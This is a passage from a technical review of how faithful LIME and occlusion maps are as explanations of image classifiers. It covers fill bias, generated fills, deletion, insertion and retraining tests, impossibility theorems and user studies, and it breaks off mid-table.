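Most of this evidence concerns images with many scattered patches, as in LIME. An occlusion map covers one square at a time, so the image looks less like a maze. Jain and colleagues found a weaker bias when they removed very large patches. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that blacking out random small patches reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most important regions first. They attribute this to the pattern of the patches, since scattered squares resemble a crossword while the important regions usually lie together.

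A single grey square still has some effect of its own, apart from what it hides. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-pixel grey square over 1,000 photographs and looked only at positions outside the hand-drawn box around the object. The probability of the correct class changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when a generator filled the square with plausible content. The difference of about 0.05 is a rough estimate of how much the network reacts to the grey itself. A change that small would hardly matter next to a drop of 0.60, but it can blur the outline of the important region. In a photograph of a nail, the probability began to fall while the grey square was still far from the nail, so the map showed a large blob around the nail.

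The objection applies to both methods but is more serious for LIME on convolutional networks. How serious it is also depends on the fill. The LIME package's mean-colour fill leaves more of the picture recognisable than grey does, but it creates the opposite problem.

### A patch of plain snow

Filling a region with its mean colour removes very little if the region was already almost one colour. The following is inferred from the formulas for LIME's scores, not from experiments.

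Suppose a superpixel contains plain snow, with a brightness of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose also that a classifier relies heavily on this patch, giving its class a probability of

0.1 + 0.8 × (average brightness of the patch)

The intact photograph gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. Since this classifier is linear, the patch's LIME coefficient is simply the change in output when the fill replaces the snow:

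| Fill | Brightness | Output | Score of the snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the patch | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 |
| White | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| Mid-grey | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Black | 0 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

Every row uses the same network and photograph. The region that determines the network's answer gets a score of zero with the package's default fill, and appears to count slightly against the class with a white fill.

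This can happen even if the classifier isn't linear. Each mask that shows the snow has a matching mask that hides it. If the fill looks the same as the snow, the two perturbed images are identical, so the network gives the same output for both, and the average difference across all such pairs is zero. Real snow has some texture, so if the network responds to that texture, the score would be near zero rather than exactly zero. More perturbed images would only make the wrong score more precise. This weakness is awkward for LIME because its best-known demonstration involves a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow. An occlusion map made with a grey square would miss a grey road for the same reason.

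Lindl and colleagues found a similar case with a photograph that an InceptionV3 network classified as "band-aid". They tried eight fixed fills: black, the mean colour of the superpixel, of the whole image and of the neighbouring superpixels, and four kinds of median. LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them. They attribute this to fills that resemble the original region and to superpixels whose shape reveals what was there.

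Even when the fill colour is suitable, the shape of the replaced region can tell the network something about what was removed. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. An Inception-v3 network had identified 92.3% of the originals. It still identified 26.4% when the fill was a blurred version of the bird, 13.3% when it was grey, 8.9% when it was a generated background and 4.4% when it was random noise. A grey bird-shaped hole in a marsh evidently still carries some information about the bird. The low figure for noise doesn't prove that noise is a neutral fill, because a network that reacts strongly to noise would also get the bird wrong.

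### Averaging over likely pixels

The split between loss and reaction at the start of this section used the average output over everything that might plausibly appear in a region. Several methods try to compute that average. In *prediction difference analysis*, which *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* adapted from the Ljubljana group's work on tables, the probability without patch w is

P(c | x without w) = sum over possible contents v of P(v | rest of the image) · P(c | x with v in place of w)

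The patch's score compares the odds of the class, P/(1 − P), with and without it:

score = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the score is 3.2.

A patch has too many possible contents to try them all, so the method draws ten samples for each patch. The simple version copies patches from the same position in other photographs. The better version looks at a slightly larger window (14 pixels wide for a 10-pixel patch) and draws the missing pixels from a normal distribution, given the pixels around them. Its maps looked more concentrated on the object. A 10-pixel patch has 215 × 215 positions in a 224-pixel image, so ten samples at each position require about 460,000 runs of the network. Processing one photograph took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network.

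With this method, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the network and is also hard to predict from its surroundings. The plain snow would therefore score near zero again, because the sampler would use the surrounding snow to fill the patch with more snow. Here the low score is intended, since a predictable patch adds no information. But the map would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network relies on snow. Gu and Tresp (2019) add that the method can fail on saturated classifiers, whose outputs are so extreme that they barely change when a patch is removed.

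### Painting with an image generator

A normal distribution over a small window can't produce a convincing background. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) replaced it with a neural network built to fill in missing parts of images. They argued that using a blur or random colours amounts to asking a "somewhat unusual question" about how the classifier responds to images outside its training distribution. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of being hidden and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, using this network to fill the hidden pixels at every step. It takes about a minute per photograph but requires a classifier whose gradients can be computed.

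They mostly searched for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when the generator invents everything else. To compare fills, they used a measure called the saliency metric, which crops the image to a box around the highlighted pixels, enlarges the crop and calculates

log(share of the image inside the box, or 0.05 if smaller) − log(probability of the class for the crop)

A lower value means a smaller crop is enough. FIDO scored −0.021 with its best generator and 0.836 with mean-colour fills. The generator's maps were slightly worse at locating objects, however, with an error of 57.0% against 53.1%. Chang and colleagues don't see this as a failure, because the maps also marked useful context, such as the net around a fish.

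DeepFill, the generator used by both FIDO and Agarwal and Nguyen, had learned to fill holes in a scene. Agarwal and Nguyen found that when it was given only a bird and had to generate the surroundings, it put feathers and beaks in the background. They therefore used it to replace parts of the image in ordinary occlusion maps and in LIME. The LIME version is called LIME-G.

On ImageNet, the generator lowered the localisation error only modestly, from 41.9% to 38.95% for occlusion maps and from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME. Drawing a box around the entire photograph gives an error of about 39%, so occlusion maps did no better than this even with the generator. On the saliency metric, LIME-G did about as well as LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen also found LIME-G more repeatable than LIME, whereas Lindl and colleagues later found it less so. The results probably differ because Agarwal and Nguyen compared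 LIME-G with grey fills, which often drove the outputs to zero, while Lindl and colleagues compared it with mean colours.

### LILI and the rose hips

To see whether LILI's newer generator made the perturbed images more realistic, Lindl and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance:

‖μ − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ + Σ_g − 2(ΣΣ_g)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the average and covariance of 2,048 internal responses of an Inception network to real photographs, and μ_g and Σ_g are the same quantities for perturbed images. With 10,000 photographs and five perturbed copies of each, the distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME with mean colours and 56.5 for LIME-G. The older generator in LIME-G therefore produced images further from real photographs than flat patches did.

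A low distance isn't sufficient either, because a generator that restored the original photograph perfectly would have a distance of zero and remove nothing. This nearly happened with a picture of three rose hips. Quickshift had left thin slivers of the fruit outside the hidden superpixels, and LaMa used them to paint the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening each hidden region by a few pixels to cover the slivers. In their example, with 8 extra pixels, LaMa painted background instead and the network's confidence dropped sharply.

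On the saliency metric, LILI averaged −1.82 over 100 photographs when regions were widened by 3 pixels and −1.69 when they were widened by 8, compared with −1.63 for LIME. The best result is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller than LIME's at the same probability. However, Lindl and colleagues picked the best of four widths on the same photographs, and the scores varied far more between photographs than between methods. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for LIME. Widening the regions also makes them overlap, so a superpixel's score partly reflects its neighbours.

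The rose hips illustrate a general problem with generated fills. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that when a dog's snout is hidden, the most likely completion is another snout. The network then receives an image of a dog with a slightly different face, so the original face scores close to zero. This score correctly shows that the particular face added little to the information in the rest of the dog, but it misleadingly suggests that the network doesn't use faces. The score also depends on what the generator learned. Two generators that complete the picture differently will produce different explanations for the same classifier, and a user can't tell from the heatmap whether a low score is due to the classifier or the generator.

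### Removing a region without painting it

Another approach, Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking, changes a convolutional network's calculation so that it needs no fill. It carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each layer, it erases the hidden area and extends the visible pixels a little way into it, by averaging neighbours, so that the filters don't respond to a sharp edge. After the layer, it updates the mask to match the new grid. At the end, it averages only over the visible part. With half of the 16-pixel patches missing, a ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Layer masking requires access to every layer, so it lacks LIME's main convenience of needing only the network's outputs.

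Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its outputs. They measure missingness bias as

sum over classes c of q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

where p_c is the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class c and q_c is the share of painted ones. If it labels half of the intact scans "healthy" but 90% of the painted ones, the bias is 0.37. Their correction, MCal, multiplies the class scores z by a matrix and adds an offset, Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected answer for a painted image matches the network's original answer for the intact one. Across medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the network or changing its design.

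The correction takes little compute and works on a black box that returns class scores, but its measure of bias is easy to satisfy. A classifier that tossed a coin for every painted scan would have no bias in this example. The correction's target is also questionable, because it trains the network to repeat its first answer even when the paint covers the tumour and a trustworthy network should become less sure. The resulting LIME scores describe the corrected model rather than the original, as they would if the network were retrained on painted images.

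### Is odd behaviour still the model's behaviour?

A defender of LIME or occlusion can reply that the network did produce those outputs. If grey patches change its label for an image from "freight car" to "jigsaw puzzle", that is a fact about the network and may be useful to know.

Replacing part of an image tests how the network responds to the altered image. That is enough for a hospital that blacks out patients' names before running a classifier, because it needs to know how the classifier responds to black boxes. The test is also fairly informative when the prediction doesn't change. If a diagnosis stays the same after a radiologist covers the label in the corner of an X-ray with black, then grey, then noise, the network probably doesn't need the label. If the diagnosis changes, the radiologist can't yet tell whether the cause was the missing label or the patch covering it. Covering an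 empty corner with a patch of the same size and colour gives a rough idea of how much the patch itself contributes.

The reply fails when the question is what the network relied on in the original photograph. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which five known features made a case an outlier. Shapley values computed from unrealistic combinations of features failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two thirds of cases when there was more noise. The model's outputs on the unrealistic combinations were distributed completely differently from its outputs on the real data.

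Unusual inputs can also be used to manipulate explanations. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes how Slack and colleagues manipulated a model's Shapley explanations by training it to differ from the original only on unrealistic inputs. Two such models would give the same answer for every ordinary photograph but receive different scores.

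## How can faithfulness be tested, and how do the two methods fare?

Researchers usually don't know what information a trained network uses, so they have nothing to check an attribution against. Some get around this by building a model whose outputs they already know how to explain. Others derive a prediction from the attribution and run the network again to test it.

### Models with known reasons

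Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough for a person to see which words they used. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, using at most ten words for any one review. They then used LIME to pick ten words per review and calculated recall, the share of the classifier's words that LIME found. Average recall was above 90% for both kinds of classifier on both sets of reviews.

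A rival procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. Occlusion maps have the same weakness when either of two regions is enough to produce the prediction.

This is good evidence that LIME works on simple text classifiers, but the conditions were favourable. Recall doesn't penalise irrelevant words, so an explanation that lists all four words a classifier uses and six it ignores still scores 100%. LIME also used 15,000 perturbed copies of each review, compared with the package's default of 1,000 for images. Removing a word from a review still leaves an ordinary list of words, whereas painting over a region of a photograph produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues did not run this test on an image network.

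Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took the idea to images by planting the evidence themselves. Ribeiro was one of the authors. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take photographs of two easily confused bird species and assign new labels by tossing a coin, so that nothing in the original pictures predicts the label.
2. Alter every photograph that has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or dimming the centre.
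3. Train a ResNet-34 network on the result and keep it if its test accuracy exceeds 95%.
4. Explain its predictions and calculate how much of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls in the region where the alteration can appear.

A network that ignored the alteration would have about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test photographs. Of 100 trained networks, 70 passed this threshold. In these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the altered region, but none of the five methods tested, including LIME with its default settings, achieved this consistently. The best, a gradient-based version of SHAP, put 69% there on average when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores.

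The methods often revealed a network's reliance on a watermark better in images that had the watermark than in images that didn't. A network can correctly classify a photograph as negative because it lacks a watermark, but LIME has little chance of revealing this reason because hiding parts of the photograph can't add one.

The 100% target is too strict for LIME, however, because the measure adds up absolute scores, so random errors don't cancel. Suppose one of 60 superpixels contains the watermark and scores 0.60, while the other 59 have true scores of zero. With the earlier standard error of 0.013, those 59 would have absolute scores averaging about 0.01 and totaling about 0.60. Only half of the attribution would fall on the watermark, even though LIME ranked it first by a wide margin.

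The default fill, a superpixel's mean colour, probably causes a different kind of failure. When the planted evidence is a dimmed region, the mean colour is also dim, so hiding the region leaves the evidence in place.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *AttributionLab* that a network trained on planted evidence may use only part of it. In one of their examples, a network reached 100% accuracy using objects at the edge of the image and ignored equally informative ones in the centre. The random labels in the bird experiment rule out reliance on anything outside the altered region, but the network could still respond to just one corner of the watermark.

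To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of several known colours and outputs the most common one. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and the background doesn't matter. They could also make the network respond erratically to any colour it wasn't designed to handle, to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar images.

They scored each map with F1, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) with recall (here, how fully the attribution covers the relevant pixels). A score of 0.5 counted as a pass. LIME failed with the Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithm. It passed with quickshift, but would have failed with a threshold of 0.6. It passed at both thresholds with Segment Anything, the network that also supplies DSEG-LIME's segments.

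Occlusion passed when the patch had exactly the background colour, a very dark grey with red, green and blue all at 20 out of 255, but failed when the patch was black. A network that ignored unfamiliar colours would have given the same output for both patches, so the failure must come from the built-in erratic response.

A hand-built colour counter is very different from a trained network, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and Segment Anything can easily outline patches of a single colour. But the experiment shows that both methods can fail on a network with a simple, known rule, and that a small change of settings can determine the result. In a real photograph, nobody knows the correct background colour. Someone can also deliberately build a model that LIME explains incorrectly.

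### Deletion and insertion curves

Most tests on trained networks check a prediction instead, like the deletion and insertion scores used earlier to compare segmentations. Each score is the area under a curve of the class probability. The deletion curve should fall quickly as one hides regions in order of importance, and the insertion curve should rise quickly as one restores them to a fully hidden image in the same order.

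In the example of the dog, both LIME and occlusion rank the face first, then the lawn, then the ball:

| Regions hidden or restored so far | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Face | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Face and lawn | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.35 | 0.90 |

If straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is 0.375 for deletion and 0.845 for insertion. Reversing the ranking swaps the two scores, because deleting regions in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the reverse order.

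All these probabilities come from the table of eight masks that LIME used to fit its surrogate. The test therefore measures how well LIME's explanation summarises the data it was fitted to, and doesn't show how the network treats an intact photograph. With 60 superpixels, the test would use combinations that LIME hadn't sampled, but if the fill is the same, any error it causes will affect both the explanation and the test.

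LIME with a mean-colour fill gave a score of zero to the patch of plain snow that the classifier relied on. A deletion test with the same fill would wrongly support that score, because the probability would hardly change. A black fill would reveal the mistake. The dispute over SLICE's accuracy also depended partly on which fill the test used.

Changing the fill is a useful check, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the network may react to the black patch itself. To measure how much such reactions matter, Zhang and colleagues ranked a set of attribution methods by insertion and by deletion, then compared these rankings with the correct one, which they knew because they had built the network. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion when the network responded erratically to unfamiliar colours, and 0.42 and 0.61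 when it ignored them. The erratic network is the more realistic case, and insertion was almost useless for ranking methods there. Neither test was very accurate even when the network ignored the colours.

Zhou and colleagues also object that if either of two features is enough for the model's answer, removing the first one changes nothing, so that feature looks useless in the test. If a classifier can recognize a dog from either its face or its tail, the deletion curve would start flat even for a correct explanation.

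*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) compares occlusion with seven other methods, not including LIME, on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for occlusion and three of the others on a ResNet-50. The middle column is from ROAD (Remove and Debias), a variant of deletion that fills the removed pixels with values calculated from their neighbours.

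| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.059 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
| Occlusion | 0.088 | 0.238 | 0.501 |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.170 | 0.642 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.616 |

Among the eight methods, occlusion ranked third on deletion but sixth on both ROAD and insertion. Integrated gradients fell from first on deletion to seventh on ROAD. Occlusion looks better or worse than Grad-CAM depending on which of two similar tests one chooses.

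Vandersmissen and Oramas attribute part of the conflict to how concentrated the maps are. Deletion tends to favour maps with scattered peaks, and insertion tends to favour smooth ones. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, but when they blurred the maps from integrated gradients, the insertion score improved from 0.50 to 0.55 and the deletion score worsened from 0.059 to 0.134.

They nevertheless found that ROAD and deletion were strongly correlated, at 0.85 for occlusion, and suggest that the test that needs less computation may be good enough. But that correlation was calculated across photographs explained by the same method. A photograph that the network classifies very confidently tends to have a large area under both curves, whatever the quality of its map. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the two tests rank the methods the same way, and in the table they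 rank them differently.

Some other changes they tried mattered less. Versions of deletion or insertion with different fills and region sizes had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 with one another. A ranking that holds across several fills is more convincing than one from a single fill, although all the versions still test the network on altered images.

### Removing regions and retraining

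In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test that addresses the problem of unfamiliar images. It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy is more likely to reflect the missing information than the unfamiliar appearance of the altered images. In their experiments, many gradient-based methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

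The study didn't test LIME or occlusion, and doing so would take a lot of computation. The test requires retraining the network and computing an attribution for every training image. For ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the attributions alone would take 1.3 billion runs of the network with LIME's default settings, or about 800 million with an occlusion map of 625 patch positions.

A bigger problem is that the attribution describes the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Suppose every dog in the training data stands on a lawn and the original network uses only the dogs' faces. A faithful attribution ranks the face first. After researchers remove the faces, a new network can learn to recognise the lawns instead and reach the same accuracy, so the test would wrongly reject the attribution. Zhou and colleagues make the general objection that two features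 may support equal accuracy and the original network may use only one of them.

The ROAD paper observes that the holes can also mislead the test. A dog-shaped hole can reveal the class, like the bird-shaped holes described earlier. A retrained network could learn from the hole's shape and stay accurate even though the attribution had correctly found the dog.

Retraining therefore tests the data as well as the model. It helps show where a dataset contains information about the label, but a radiologist who wants to know why an existing network gave a particular diagnosis needs evidence about that network.

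### Replacing the weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which compared heatmaps with an edge detector, also tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and made a new map at each stage. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing much of what the network learned.

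Some gradient methods fail because of how they pass information back to the pixels. Vandersmissen and Oramas cite research which found that deconvolution and a related method, guided backpropagation, partly reconstruct the image because they change the rule for handling negative values on the way back. The outlines of the dog then appear in the map whether or not the network has learned to recognize dogs.

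LIME and occlusion calculate every score from the network's outputs, without a backward pass, so the scores can persist after the weights are randomised only if the differences between outputs do. Suppose a three-class network with random weights in its top layer gives "dog" a probability of about 0.33 wherever the grey square lies. The occlusion score of the face then falls from 0.60 to almost zero.

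The heatmaps may still look alike for two reasons. Software often stretches each map to the full range of colours, which can make differences of 0.001 look as vivid as differences of 0.6. LIME's maps also keep the same superpixel outlines before and after the change, which a measure of structural similarity may detect. Comparing the scores themselves avoids both problems.

Both methods compute their scores from the network's outputs, so this test is easy for them to pass. Even an occlusion map that mostly reflects the trained network's reaction to the grey patch would pass, because random weights would change that reaction too. A pass therefore shows only that the map has some connection with the trained network, though a failure would be alarming.

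### R² as a warning sign

LIME has a built-in check, the R² of its surrogate, but few studies report it for each image. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) did so in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, for networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They used 1,367 images rated by 25 people, and six pre-trained networks with frozen weights. For each network, they trained a small additional network, or head, to turn its internal responses into a predicted rating. They trained ten versions of each head, varying the random seed and the division of the data.

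For LIME, each image was divided into at most 150 superpixels, and the network was run on 1,200 perturbed copies, with each superpixel kept with a probability of 0.7. The table shows the local fit, the average correlation between LIME maps from different versions of the same network, and how well the predictions matched the authenticity ratings after allowing for people's separate ratings of image quality.

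| Network | Mean R² | Range of R² | Correlation between versions' maps | Match with authenticity beyond quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.60 | 0.29–0.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.30–0.79 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.54 | 0.24–0.82 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.48 | 0.27–0.77 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.44 | 0.21–0.79 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.44 | 0.23–0.77 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

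On average, the surrogates left between 40% and 56% of the variation in the outputs unexplained. The worst fits have an R² not far above the 0.12 or so that pure noise would give with 150 coefficients and 1,200 copies. An average for the whole dataset would hide these cases, so it makes sense to report R² with every map.

Re Depaolini and Hasson argue that if the surrogate fits poorly, its coefficients are not a reliable summary of the network. That is right for predicting what the network will do when particular regions disappear, but a coefficient can still be a correct average. For the classifier that needs a dog's face, tail and paws, R² is only 0.43, yet LIME's score of 1/4 for each region is exactly the average effect of showing it. R² is low here because this effect varies greatly with what else is visible. A low R² can also have other causes, such as the badly scaled kernel that produced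 the near-zero values in the GLIME experiments.

A high R² does not guarantee faithfulness either. It measures the fit on perturbed images, so a surrogate can achieve a high R² by accurately reproducing the network's reaction to the fill. It also does not show whether the network uses sensible evidence. The two VGG networks had the best fits in the table, but their predictions followed image quality and, beyond that, were almost unrelated to authenticity.

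### Do networks that behave alike get the same explanation?

Re Depaolini and Hasson also compared maps between different networks and found generally weak agreement. For LIME, the correlations were low overall and highest between the two VGG networks. For a form of occlusion that averages the effects of patches 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide, they were close to zero on average, except for 0.35 between the VGG pair. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that predicting people's ratings well is not enough to identify which parts of an image people relied on.

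That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations are not evidence that LIME or occlusion misdescribed the networks. Two networks can reach similar accuracy using different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. The networks may also not have behaved very similarly. Their predictions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.50 and 0.63, and two sets of predictions that each correlate at 0.6 with the same ratings can correlate with each other at anything from −0.28 to 1.

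The high agreement between versions of one network is also less impressive than it looks, because the versions shared frozen weights and differed only in their heads.

The two methods can also be compared on the same model. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 versions, LIME's surrogates fitted the combined model fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. But the LIME maps correlated with the occlusion maps at only 0.5 to 0.6, and they concluded that LIME could not substitute for occlusion here. Some disagreement was inevitable, since LIME hid about 30% of the image at a time and used different regions, while occlusion hid one patch.

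Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods, called this the disagreement problem in 2022. Zhang and colleagues found no consensus among methods even on their hand-built colour counter, which suggests that understanding a model better does not make the problem go away.

Disagreement between methods is a poor test of faithfulness, because the methods may measure different things. Agreement is only slightly more informative. If LIME and occlusion use the same grey fill, they may agree because they share an error. Agreement between occlusion and a gradient method is better evidence, because gradients don't depend on the fill.

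### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring some aspects of a model's behaviour. The proof assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients. It covers LIME and occlusion only if they are also complete and linear.

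Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output over some baseline. For LIME and occlusion, the natural baseline is the fully replaced image. Neither method is complete in general. For the earlier classifier that needs the face, tail and paws, the scores should add up to 1, but they add up to 3 for occlusion and 3/4 for wide-kernel LIME. Both methods are complete when the effects of the regions are additive, apart from the effect of LIME's small ridge penalty.

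Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. The LIME package's default scores have this property if the superpixels and masks stay the same, as the formula for their limits showed. Occlusion scores have it too, because each is a difference between two outputs.

The version of LIME in the 2016 paper is not linear, because it selects a limited number of superpixels. Suppose it can select only one, and that one network relies on the face and another on the tail, with each region scoring 0.6 for its network. A linear method would score both regions 0.3 for the average of the two networks, but LIME can show only one of them.

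The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to either method, but a simpler argument leads to a similar limit. LIME and occlusion learn about a network only from its outputs on the original image and on copies with regions replaced. Any two networks that give the same outputs on those images get the same scores, even if they differ on other images. Suppose two networks both give "dog" a probability of 0.90 for the photograph and 0.30 when grey covers the face, but brightening the face slightly raises the probability in one network and lowers it in the other. The face gets an occlusion score of 0.60 in both networks, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments also suggest such a limit, with LIME performing close to random guessing on image data.

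They advise defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it, such as a brightened face for the question about brightness.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns complicated models, which no simple list of scores could explain accurately. It also proves that, even for very simple functions, a single group of correlated features is enough to make accurate scores for individual features impossible. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. LIME's superpixels are groups of pixels too, but the segmentation algorithm chooses them by colour and position, not by which pixels the network uses together.

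Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that two other reasonable demands, robustness and what they call recourse, conflict. Scores provide recourse if they point to a limited change that would alter the decision. They gave counterexamples for several methods, including LIME.

An invented example shows why the demands conflict. A program accepts photographs with a brightness of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, and a user can change the brightness by up to 0.1. The score should show that the user needs to darken the picture at 0.45 and brighten it at 0.55, so its sign has to change somewhere in between. A robust score would have to change gradually and pass through zero. A score of zero would mean that brightness doesn't matter, even though changing it at that point would get the photograph accepted.

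## Do these explanations help people notice a faulty model?

A faithful map is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people did so with LIME, using a classifier they had deliberately trained badly.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell wolves from huskies using features from an early layer of the Inception network. They chose the 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

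Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but it had mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

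| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The drop in trust is probably not a fluke. If no student went from distrust to trust, seven changed their minds in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 64 tries. But the explanations may not account for the whole drop. The same students answered twice, and being asked again is a hint that something is wrong. Nobody saw the photographs a second time without explanations, or with a different kind of explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of LIME from that of a second look.

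It also included no sound classifier. A student who lost trust in any classifier after seeing its explanation would have counted as a success here, and the study couldn't have detected such false alarms. The fault was also unusually easy to find. Snow is visible and fills much of the picture, both mistakes pointed to it, and 12 students had thought of it without help. (Under the package's mean-colour fill, plain snow might not have been highlighted at all.)

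In a study of text classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a procedure that removes the most influential words one after another. People recruited online chose between two classifiers that sorted posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had learned from email headers and authors' names, and scored 94.0% on the usual test data but only 57.3% on new web pages. The other, trained with much of this material removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same two sets. Most people picked the second classifier with either kind of explanation, though LIME did better. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing influential words at all. Words are also easier to interpret than patches of a photograph, because a highlighted "Posting" is obviously irrelevant to religion.

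### The same task with separate groups

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) returned to wolves and huskies with a stronger design. They tested occlusion and five gradient-based methods, but not LIME, and put each participant in one group of about 30 people. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. One group got no heatmaps, and another got maps of what tends to catch the eye, computed without the classifier.

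The classifier misclassified half of the wolf and husky photographs, so a participant who assumed it always named the right animal would have predicted its answer correctly only half the time. Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment with two families of leaves and with two species of fox. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sessions.

| Task | No heatmap | Map made without the classifier | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
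|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 61.6% | 58.6% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 55.4% | 53.7% |

Occlusion's gain was statistically significant only for wolves and huskies. That result is good evidence that people can learn something about a biased classifier from occlusion maps, since neither a second look nor just having a heatmap can explain it. But participants were asked to predict the classifier's answers, not to decide whether it was fit for use. Someone who fully understood that the classifier relied on the background should have been right nearly every time, and the occlusion group reached only 78.1% in the last session.

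No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. This would also explain the success with snow, where knowing the location is almost enough to identify the feature. Colin and colleagues found some support for their explanation, as the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike in the fox task than in the other tasks. But there were only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

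They also found that a method's score on the deletion test poorly predicted how much it helped people. If anything, methods with better scores helped less.

### Can people tell a sound model from a faulty one?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) included a sound model for comparison, which the original husky study lacked. They asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. One faulty model was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles.

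The heatmaps came from three gradient methods, so the ratings are not evidence about LIME or occlusion:

| Heatmap | Sound model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
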